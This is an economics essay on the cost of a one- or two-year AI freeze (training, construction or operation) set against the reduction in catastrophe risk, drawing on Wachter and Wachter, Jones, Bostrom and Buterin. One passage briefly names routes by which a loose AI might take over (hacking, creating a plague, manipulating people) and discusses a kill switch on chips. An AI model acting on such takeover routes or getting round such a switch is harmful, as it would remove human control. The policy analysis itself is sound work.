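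A delay would also increase government borrowing. Philip Luck of the think tank CSIS estimates that federal deficits would rise by about $300 billion over ten years if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year, according to a summary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Scaled to the middle case, his estimate implies that a one-year delay would add roughly $270 billion to deficits over a decade if the economy never made up the lost growth.

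### What AI companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask how productive AI would have to be for the hyperscalers' spending to make sense, rather than which tasks it can do.

In the model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar it spends earns just enough to cover wear and the return its investors require. If AI becomes twice as productive, the ideal stock of AI equipment doubles. Growth in that stock therefore shows how much more productive managers think AI has become.

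The five largest companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts about four years, so that a quarter of it needs replacing each year. If the $155 billion was just enough to replace what wore out, the companies owned $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 through 2027 they are on course to spend $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times that amount. If *m* is the factor by which the stock grows, then:

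3.95 = 0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *m*

The first term is the cost of replacing a year's worn-out equipment, the second is the cost of the expansion, and the third is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment in the larger stock for three more years. Solving the equation gives *m* ≈ 2.7, so managers are behaving as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive.

That jump alone would raise US GDP by 5.4 percent by 2030, or about 0.8 points a year. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that 2029 and 2030 each bring a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size:

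| Further jumps | Probability | Rise in GDP by 2030 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points |

The 50 percent is an assumption, chosen because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. The 2.7 is better supported, but it measures managers' beliefs, which could be wrong. Telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers turned out to need. The hyperscalers could also be overspending because each hopes to win a market that only one or two of them can dominate. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter say that if the productivity boom never comes, this spending will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

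Even if they are right, a delay would cost somewhat less than the GDP figures suggest. With no further jumps, the AI industry produces about $1.3 trillion a year more than before the boom, but it also spends about $290 billion a year more on replacing equipment, which is more than a fifth of the extra output. A country that waited a year would postpone that expense too.

### Explosive growth

Some industry leaders expect much faster growth. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years, which would require growth of 12 to 15 percent a year. If normal growth is 2 percent, a one-year delay would leave GDP 10 to 13 percent lower, a loss of $3.5 trillion to $4.4 trillion in the first year.

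Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could arrive around 2028. Wachter and Wachter translate this into 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year, for a total of $52 trillion, or about one and a half times today's US GDP. Adding that much output would take about three further jumps, one more than their most extreme scenario includes.

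The present-value formula doesn't work here, because if the economy grows faster than the discount rate, a permanent loss has an infinite present value, however small it is at first. McCluskey's scenario for share prices, with growth of 30 percent a year by 2040, has the same problem. It may be more useful to say that people would reach each year's living standard a year later. That is a serious loss for someone who dies in the meantime, but a small one for most people who were going to become several times richer anyway.

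### What the productivity data show

US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle.

Some economists think AI is already raising productivity. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported one expert's view that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which a new technology can lower measured productivity at first, while companies spend time and money learning to use it, and raise it later.

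Most of the evidence attributes the recent improvement in U.S. productivity to causes other than AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues, finds that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the improvement mostly began before companies were using generative AI. Other Federal Reserve research attributes much of the improvement to higher investment and heavier use of existing equipment and workers, according to *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026).

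Luck attributes the rise in output per hour to the pandemic. He argues that companies kept more workers than they needed because hiring had become so difficult, and that output per hour rose as they gradually let the surplus go. He compared industries and found that this labor hoarding explained which of them had improved, while none of six measures of AI use did. He also cites San Francisco Federal Reserve estimates that adjust for how hard companies work their staff and machines. By that measure, total factor productivity grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by 2.5 percent (Huxiu).

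Furman wrote in November that he could see a small productivity gain from AI "if you squint". In July he had put AI's total contribution since 2019 at about half a percentage point. If all of that came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it would average about 0.14 points a year, close to Penn Wharton's forecast.

An effect of that size is easy to miss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put third-quarter growth at 3.6 percent, then revised it by about nine times the yearly boost that Furman's estimate implies. The data still make it unlikely that AI was adding a full percentage point a year by early 2026. But they can't show what AI will add in 2028, and a freeze would mostly delay gains that haven't arrived yet.

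### Why the gap might close

The largest totals in the first table come from assuming that AI raises growth forever. If the boost eventually ends, the delayed economy catches up and the losses stop. In Acemoglu's forecast, AI raises productivity by 0.7 percent over ten years, so after a one-year delay the economy would reach the same level in the eleventh year. The present value of the loss would be about $0.2 trillion instead of $0.8 trillion. Applying the same reasoning to Penn Wharton's fading boost cuts the loss from $1.7 trillion to roughly $0.85 trillion. In the middle case, a half-point boost that lasted ten years would give a loss of about $1.5 trillion.

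The economy could also catch up by growing faster than usual after the freeze. One reason to expect this is that AI research doesn't depend only on new chips. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. The world's AI computing power also tripled in 2025, so together the two multiply what developers can do by about nine a year. If a construction freeze stopped computing power from growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, developers could still do three times as much after a year, a gain that normally takes six months. A one-year freeze would then delay AI by about half a year.

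The true delay would probably be longer, because researchers find better algorithms by running many small experiments, which also need chips. The delay from a training freeze would depend heavily on whether the law allowed these experiments. If it did, developers could save up a year's improvements and use them all in the first model they trained afterward.

Companies could also keep learning to use the models they already have. Furman estimates that only about 10 percent of companies have worked out how to get large productivity gains from AI. Most haven't seriously tried, and some are less productive for now because they pay people to experiment with it. He thinks productivity would keep rising even if models never improved again, because people use only a small part of what today's models can do (Yicai).

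If the United States froze AI alone, foreign developers would keep working. American companies could later buy or copy what they had built, which is usually faster than inventing it. That would help American productivity recover, though some of the profits would go abroad.

### Why the gap might last

A freeze could also damage the industry's ability to grow. Chipmakers that lost their largest customers would cancel new factories, which take years to build. Some researchers and engineers would change careers or move to countries without a freeze. Electricians who left data-center work might not come back.

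If equipment depreciates by 25 percent a year, the rate Wachter and Wachter use, a two-year ban on new chips would leave 56 percent of the starting stock. Output in their model falls less than equipment does, so the industry would still produce about 83 percent as much as before. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because old chips lose much of their value when better ones appear, and a ban would keep the better ones out.

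Wachter and Wachter's model of investment offers a rough guide to the speed of the recovery. They assume that from 2029 companies each year close a third of the gap between the equipment they have and the equipment they want, because factories and power connections take time to build. If the productivity gap closed at the same speed, 13 percent of it would remain after five years. In the middle case, the total loss would be about $0.5 trillion, close to the $0.4 trillion for a straight-line recovery.

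Fear of another freeze could do more lasting harm if it led investors to permanently require a higher return from AI projects. If they required 16 percent instead of the 15 percent Wachter and Wachter assume, companies in their model would own 3.6 percent less AI equipment and produce 1.2 percent less with it. If AI makes up 8 percent of the economy, as in their scenario with no further jumps, GDP would be permanently 0.1 percent lower. That would cost $1.1 trillion, more than twice the cost of a one-year delay in the middle case if the economy catches up within five years.

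### How long each freeze would delay AI

A training freeze would probably cause the shortest delay, at least at first, because companies could keep using today's models and learning from them. Penn Wharton's projection depends largely on how quickly businesses adopt AI, which a training freeze would barely slow.

An operating freeze would stop adoption as well as research. Companies that had relearned how to work without AI might hesitate to rely on it again, so the delay could be longer than the freeze. The table uses the middle case of half a percentage point a year. The six-month delay for a construction freeze comes from the calculation about chips and algorithms, and the other two delays are guesses.

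| One-year freeze | Delay | GDP loss in the first year | Total if recovered over five years | Total if never recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 months | $43 billion | $0.1 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Construction | 6 months | $85 billion | $0.2 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| Operating | 15 months | $213 billion | $0.5 trillion | $7.1 trillion |

A second year of a training freeze would probably cost more than the first, because companies would run out of easy ways to use the existing models. For anyone who expects explosive growth, three months is far too low an estimate of the delay from a one-year freeze. Such growth depends on models much more capable than today's, so a one-year ban on training them would delay it by most of a year.

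The lost growth overlaps with the value of the AI services that users lose during an operating freeze. A law firm that can't use AI for a year is less productive that year, and both estimates include that lost productivity. Only growth lost after the chips are turned back on should be added to the value of the lost services.

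## Weighing the cost against the reduction in risk

A freeze is worth its cost only if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe enough. Economists can roughly estimate the cost, and governments have a standard figure for the value of saving a life, but nobody has good evidence on how much a freeze of a year or two would reduce the risk.

### What can be added up

The largest number in this debate is the fall in the value of shares, about $17 trillion for American households in McCluskey's scenario. Adding it to lost GDP would count much of the same loss twice.

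Adding the fall in GDP to the fall in share prices counts the same lost profits twice. If a freeze costs a chipmaker $10 billion in profits, US GDP falls by $10 billion, because GDP includes profits. The chipmaker's shares also lose about $10 billion in value, because a share price is the present value of future profits, but the country's total loss is still $10 billion.

Part of the fall in share prices is a transfer of wealth rather than lost output. When investors demand a higher risk premium, share prices fall even if companies earn as much as before, so today's owners lose and the people who buy from them gain. The estimates for an AI bust already include the spending that households cut when share prices fall.

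Adding the value of a data center's lost construction to the value of all the services it would have sold counts some of the value twice, because a data center is valuable for the services it will sell. Output lost during a freeze, services lost from existing data centers, and growth lost after the freeze ends overlap less.

### The break-even risk reduction

If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. US agencies use about $10 million, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

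At that price, avoiding a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans is worth $3,400 trillion, or $3.4 quadrillion. The break-even risk reduction is the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe that would justify a freeze:

break-even risk reduction = cost of the freeze ÷ value of avoiding the catastrophe

| Cost | Where the figure comes from | Break-even fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
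| $0.4 trillion | Furman's reversal, over two years | 0.012 points (1 in 8,500) |
| $1.3 trillion | GDP 2% lower for two years | 0.04 points (1 in 2,600) |
| $5.6 trillion | Growth lost to a two-year construction freeze, never recovered | 0.16 points (1 in 600) |
| $17 trillion | Two-year operating freeze with a 90% cut, lost growth never recovered | 0.5 points (1 in 200) |

The $5.6 trillion is twice the estimate for a one-year construction freeze. The $17 trillion combines the upper estimates of lost output and lost services with the middle forecast of AI's effect on growth.

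At $10 million per life, a freeze costing $0.4 trillion would break even if it prevented 40,000 deaths on average, about as many as occur on US roads each year. For example, a 1-in-8,500 chance of saving everyone in the United States would be enough.

### Why the multiplication fails for large risks

The $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for a slightly more dangerous job, so it can't simply be scaled up to large ones. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the economy produces per person in a year. The $3.4 quadrillion is about a hundred years of US GDP, which the country could never pay.

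Each dollar people give up hurts more than the one before. A family that loses 1 percent of its income might eat out less, while one that loses half might lose its home. The simple multiplication ignores this, so it works only when the cost per person is small. A $1.3 trillion freeze would cost about $3,800 per person over two years, which is probably small enough. A $17 trillion freeze would cost $50,000 per person and would need to reduce risk by more than the table shows.

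The break-even figures also depend on when the catastrophe would happen. The average 40-year-old American can expect to live about 40 more years, but would have only 30 left if the catastrophe came in ten years. Jones therefore lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million, then discounts it for the delay to about $6.8 million. This raises every break-even figure in the table by roughly half.

Correcting other omissions would make the break-even figures smaller. The value of a statistical life measures what people would pay to avoid their own deaths, so it leaves out future generations. The calculation also leaves out people outside the United States, though including them would require including the foreign costs of a freeze as well.

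### How much risk AI's benefits might justify

An earlier paper, by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. In its simple model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society decides how many years to run it, then switches it off for good and keeps the higher living standard. The best time to stop is when:

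value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = AI's growth rate ÷ yearly risk

Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so the left side is about 6 today. The right side is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or 10, so running the AI is worthwhile at first. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises until it reaches 10.

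How quickly well-being rises with consumption depends on risk aversion, a number that measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. If it is 2 or more, well-being can't rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume.

| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterward | Total risk of extinction |
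|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The answer also depends heavily on the yearly risk. If the risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the right side of the equation falls to 5. That is already below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones stresses that both figures are "completely made up", so his results show how the trade-off works but can't determine what society should do.

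Explosive growth does not change the results much when risk aversion is 2 or more, because well-being then has an upper limit that even infinite consumption can't exceed. Longer lives have a larger effect, and Jones finds that people might reasonably accept a large risk of extinction if AI also saves lives by curing diseases. Poorer people would accept more risk than richer people, since extra consumption is worth more to them.

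Jones compares running AI with stopping it permanently, rather than with freezing it for one or two years. Houlden (2024) extended the model to temporary pauses, during which AI can become safer. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

### How much to spend on safety

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that advanced AI will be built and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. In his main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He counts only the lives of people alive today.

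In this case, he finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. He then runs the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, and the average result is 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent is best in 65 percent of the runs, and spending nothing is best in 33 percent, usually because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

The 15.8 percent figure is hard to reconcile with his assumptions. Spending that much for ten years would cost each person about 1.6 years of income and lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This part of the model values a life at about 120 years of consumption, so a fall of 0.33 percentage points is worth only 0.4 years of consumption, about a quarter of what the spending costs.

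The reason appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. If both were measured in years, the best choice in the main case would be to spend nothing. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP would be right if the risk were 10 percent, and spending 8.3 percent, which Jones gives for a risk of 0.5 percent, would be right if it were 5 percent. His case for heavy spending therefore requires a much larger risk than he assumes, though many AI researchers believe the risk is at least that large.

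The break-even figures for a freeze don't have this problem, because they compare one total cost with one total benefit, and neither does Jones's comparison with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The $1.3 trillion estimate assumes a 2 percent loss of GDP for two years, which also adds up to 4 percent of one year's GDP.

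At $10 million per life, the Covid response was worth its cost if it reduced the risk of death by about 0.034 percentage points, roughly a ninth of the total risk. Jones says the comparison has many limitations and that few people think the 4 percent was the ideal amount. People could also see Covid killing their neighbors, and many stayed home without being ordered to.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives an even higher willingness to pay. Its model assumes that AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year. It implies that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove even a risk of catastrophe of around 1 percent, which is at the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates. A two-year freeze would cost far less, but it would not remove the whole risk.

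### Bostrom's case against a long wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts the people who would die before superintelligence arrives. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing aging. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

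Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between building it now and never building it, building it now gives a longer expected life whenever:

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

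A temporary delay is a different choice, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. The best delay in Bostrom's basic model depends on the risk today and on the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year:

| Risk removed each year | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
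| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays are best when progress in reducing the risk is moderate, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast.

Under Bostrom's assumptions, when the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about 2.3 percentage points. That is almost 200 times the break-even reduction for a freeze that costs $0.4 trillion, and 14 times that for a freeze that costs $5.6 trillion. The dollar calculation assumes that nobody dies because of the delay. In Bostrom's model, people who die while waiting lose more than a thousand years of life, as everyone would in a catastrophe, so the delay has to save about as many people as die because of it.

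His model exaggerates the number of deaths in a short delay. It converts a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. With the actual death rate, the break-even for a year's delay falls to about 0.65 percentage points. It would be lower still for a one-year construction freeze, which might delay AI by only six months.

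The result also depends on superintelligence curing aging almost immediately, and Bostrom considers only people alive now. He had planned to study the interests of future generations as well but left that for later work. In 2003 he argued that from their perspective even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position he finds in the paper "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

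Bostrom thinks some pauses could be worthwhile. He expects safety research to speed up once developers have AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, because researchers can then study the system itself. In his more detailed model, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months after AGI arrives, then 25 percent a year for about a year, and more slowly later. Across eight versions of this model with an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause lasts between zero and 1.3 years. It begins when AGI is ready, which may be well after the freezes now under discussion.

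### How large the risk is

Jones cites a survey in which more than 2,500 AI researchers estimated the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and the average was above 10 percent. The results appeared in 2024, so they don't reflect advances in AI since then. AI researchers also have no special record of predicting catastrophes.

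The table shows what share of the total risk a freeze would have to remove to break even.

| Cost of the freeze | Total risk: 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 trillion | 12% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $1.3 trillion | 38% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| $5.6 trillion | Impossible | 16% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| $17 trillion | Impossible | 50% | 10% | 5% |

Someone who accepts the researchers' median estimate of the risk could support a $1.3 trillion freeze even if it removed less than a hundredth of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent would need the freeze to remove more than a third of it. For people who think the risk is far below 0.01 percent, no freeze in the table is worthwhile, even if it eliminated the risk.

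### What a year or two could achieve

A freeze lowers the risk from AI only if people use the time for work that would otherwise come too late: solving technical problems, writing laws, building defenses or negotiating agreements.

If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, delaying dangerous AI by a year would lower a 5 percent risk by half a percentage point. That would be worth $17 trillion, 13 times the cost of a freeze that reduces GDP by 2 percent for two years. If research removes only 0.5 percent a year, the gain would be $0.85 trillion, less than the cost of the freeze. The freeze would break even if research removed about 0.8 percent of the remaining risk each year, but no one has measured the actual rate.

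The kind of freeze affects that rate. Researchers who study how models behave need chips and capable models. A training freeze would leave them with today's models and perhaps cheaper chips. An operating freeze could take away both, unless the government reserved some of the remaining capacity for them.

Buterin claims that a year of emergency effort can achieve as much as a hundred ordinary years. If he is right, even a short freeze would be extremely valuable. If an ordinary year removed 1 percent of the remaining risk, a hundred of them would remove 63 percent, reducing a 5 percent risk to 1.8 percent. But he offers no evidence for the ratio and assumes that the world is already alarmed enough to respond to AI as it would to a war. A moratorium that Congress passed mainly because of electricity bills would not produce that effort.

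Buterin gives another reason in *d/acc* that doesn't depend on faster research. If a dangerous AI were already loose, cutting the world's computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could determine whether people stopped it. He would also use the time to strengthen defenses against the ways an AI might take over, such as hacking computers, creating a plague or manipulating people. Most of this reasoning applies to a freeze during an emergency rather than a ban on construction years earlier.

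### Postponement, evasion and catching up

A common objection is that a freeze would only postpone the danger. If AI were just as risky when work resumed, the freeze would not have changed the total probability of catastrophe.

Postponement still has some value, as Ord's argument about progress and extinction implies. If there is a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe, delaying it by a year gives each person a 5 percent chance of living a year longer. At Jones's value of $250,000 per year of life, that is worth $12,500 per American, or about $4.3 trillion nationwide. This is more than the $1.3 trillion of lost output but less than the highest estimates of lost growth. If the risk is 1 percent, the value falls to $0.85 trillion.

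A freeze might not delay the danger, because companies could build elsewhere. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge points to Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Construction continued in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Data-center capacity in the Middle East is on course to triple in five years.

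Purser contrasts data centers with nuclear weapons programs, which need rare materials that governments can control. Data centers need land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and only the most advanced chips are easy to restrict. The United States has a lot of influence over their supply, but export bans encourage countries such as China to develop their own. She thinks America should use that influence to negotiate on AI safety rather than impose the Sanders bill's conditions on labor and the environment, and she asks what Congress would do with the time it gained.

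A freeze could make AI more dangerous if careful developers obey it and careless ones don't. Bostrom lists several ways this might happen. Work could move to less cooperative countries or secret programs. An exemption for national security could shift it to the military, where the public would know less about it. Countries could accuse each other of cheating, and enforcement could require a powerful surveillance system. He also worries that a freeze could cause a recession and make people more hostile to one another.

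AI models could also improve suddenly when a training freeze ended. At the recent pace, better algorithms and more chips multiply developers' effective computing power by about nine each year. If that continued through a two-year training freeze, the first new models could have 81 times the effective computing power of the last ones. Governments would then have less time to notice and fix problems at intermediate levels of ability. A construction freeze would limit the jump in effective computing power to about ninefold if it kept physical computing power from growing, but it would let training continue during the freeze.

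### If the risk stays the same or rises

In this calculation, a tiny reduction in risk is worth trillions of dollars, so an increase of the same size costs just as much. The table uses a freeze cost of $1.3 trillion and excludes the value of postponement.

| Effect on the probability of catastrophe | Value of the effect | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.5 points | +$17 trillion | +$15.7 trillion |
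| Falls by 0.04 points | +$1.3 trillion | About zero |
| No change | 0 | −$1.3 trillion |
| Rises by 0.04 points | −$1.3 trillion | −$2.6 trillion |
| Rises by 0.5 points | −$17 trillion | −$18.3 trillion |

A person who is unsure could average these possibilities. Suppose the freeze has a 50 percent chance of doing nothing, a 30 percent chance of lowering the risk by half a point, and a 20 percent chance of raising it by half a point. On average the risk falls by 0.05 points, which is worth $1.7 trillion, slightly more than the freeze costs. If the last two chances are 25 percent each, the average effect is zero and no expected benefit offsets the cost.

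The economic estimates matter much less than they first seem to, because small changes in the judged probabilities of harm and benefit reverse the answer. Cutting the cost of the freeze from $1.3 trillion to $0.4 trillion improves the result by $0.9 trillion, while moving five percentage points of probability from harm to benefit improves it by $1.7 trillion.

Some economists think faster development could itself reduce the danger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes work in which speeding up technology never raises existential risk, because safety arrives sooner too. Jones describes a similar idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend enough on safety. Faster growth could end that period sooner. If so, a freeze would be harmful even if every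 country obeyed it. The argument is weaker if AI is the main danger and advances faster than safety does.

### Freezing now or keeping the option

A government could instead build the ability to freeze AI and wait to see whether it needs it. Buterin prefers this, and a simple formula compares its cost with that of an immediate freeze:

expected cost = cost of building the switch + probability of using it × cost of an operating freeze

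Suppose the switch costs $20 billion to build and there is a 10 percent chance that governments use it. A two-year operating freeze with a 90 percent cut might cost about $4 trillion if the economy later recovered the lost growth. The expected cost is then:

$0.02 trillion + 0.10 × $4 trillion = $0.42 trillion

The expected cost of waiting is about a third of the $1.3 trillion cost of freezing now, even though a later freeze would cost three times as much. Waiting is cheaper as long as the chance of using the switch is below about 32 percent. The $20 billion and 10 percent figures are only illustrative.

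The switch would justify its cost if it lowered the total risk by about 0.012 percentage points. If the total risk is 5 percent and half of all possible catastrophes would come with a clear warning, the switch would need to prevent only about 1 in 200 of the catastrophes in that half. It would do nothing about the other half, so people who expect no warning, or who expect governments to ignore one, have a good reason to prefer an early freeze.

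Bostrom's work supports deciding later, based on evidence. In one version of his model, developers test a finished AI repeatedly and can wait longer if it keeps failing. This testing improves expected well-being in two different scenarios. In the first, it lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In the second, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because developers stop waiting once an AI has passed enough tests.

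He also warns that pausing too early could make a later pause harder. If nothing bad happens, people may conclude that the first pause was pointless and refuse to accept another, even in an emergency, when their political support would be more valuable.

Even an unused switch would lower share prices somewhat. If it raised the probability of a freeze by 10 percentage points and a freeze would cut share prices by 28 percent, prices should fall by about 2.8 percent. American households would lose roughly $1.7 trillion in wealth and might spend $46 billion a year less. Both losses are about a tenth of what they would be if a freeze were certain.

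The switch would also take time to become useful, because existing chips don't have it. If the world's AI computing power kept tripling each year, chips made before the requirement would account for about 11 percent of the total after two years and 4 percent after three. Governments could not cut computing power by 90 percent or more without finding and closing older data centers until the old chips' share fell to 10 percent. A construction freeze would delay that point, because the old chips would remain in use and companies would install few new ones with the switch.
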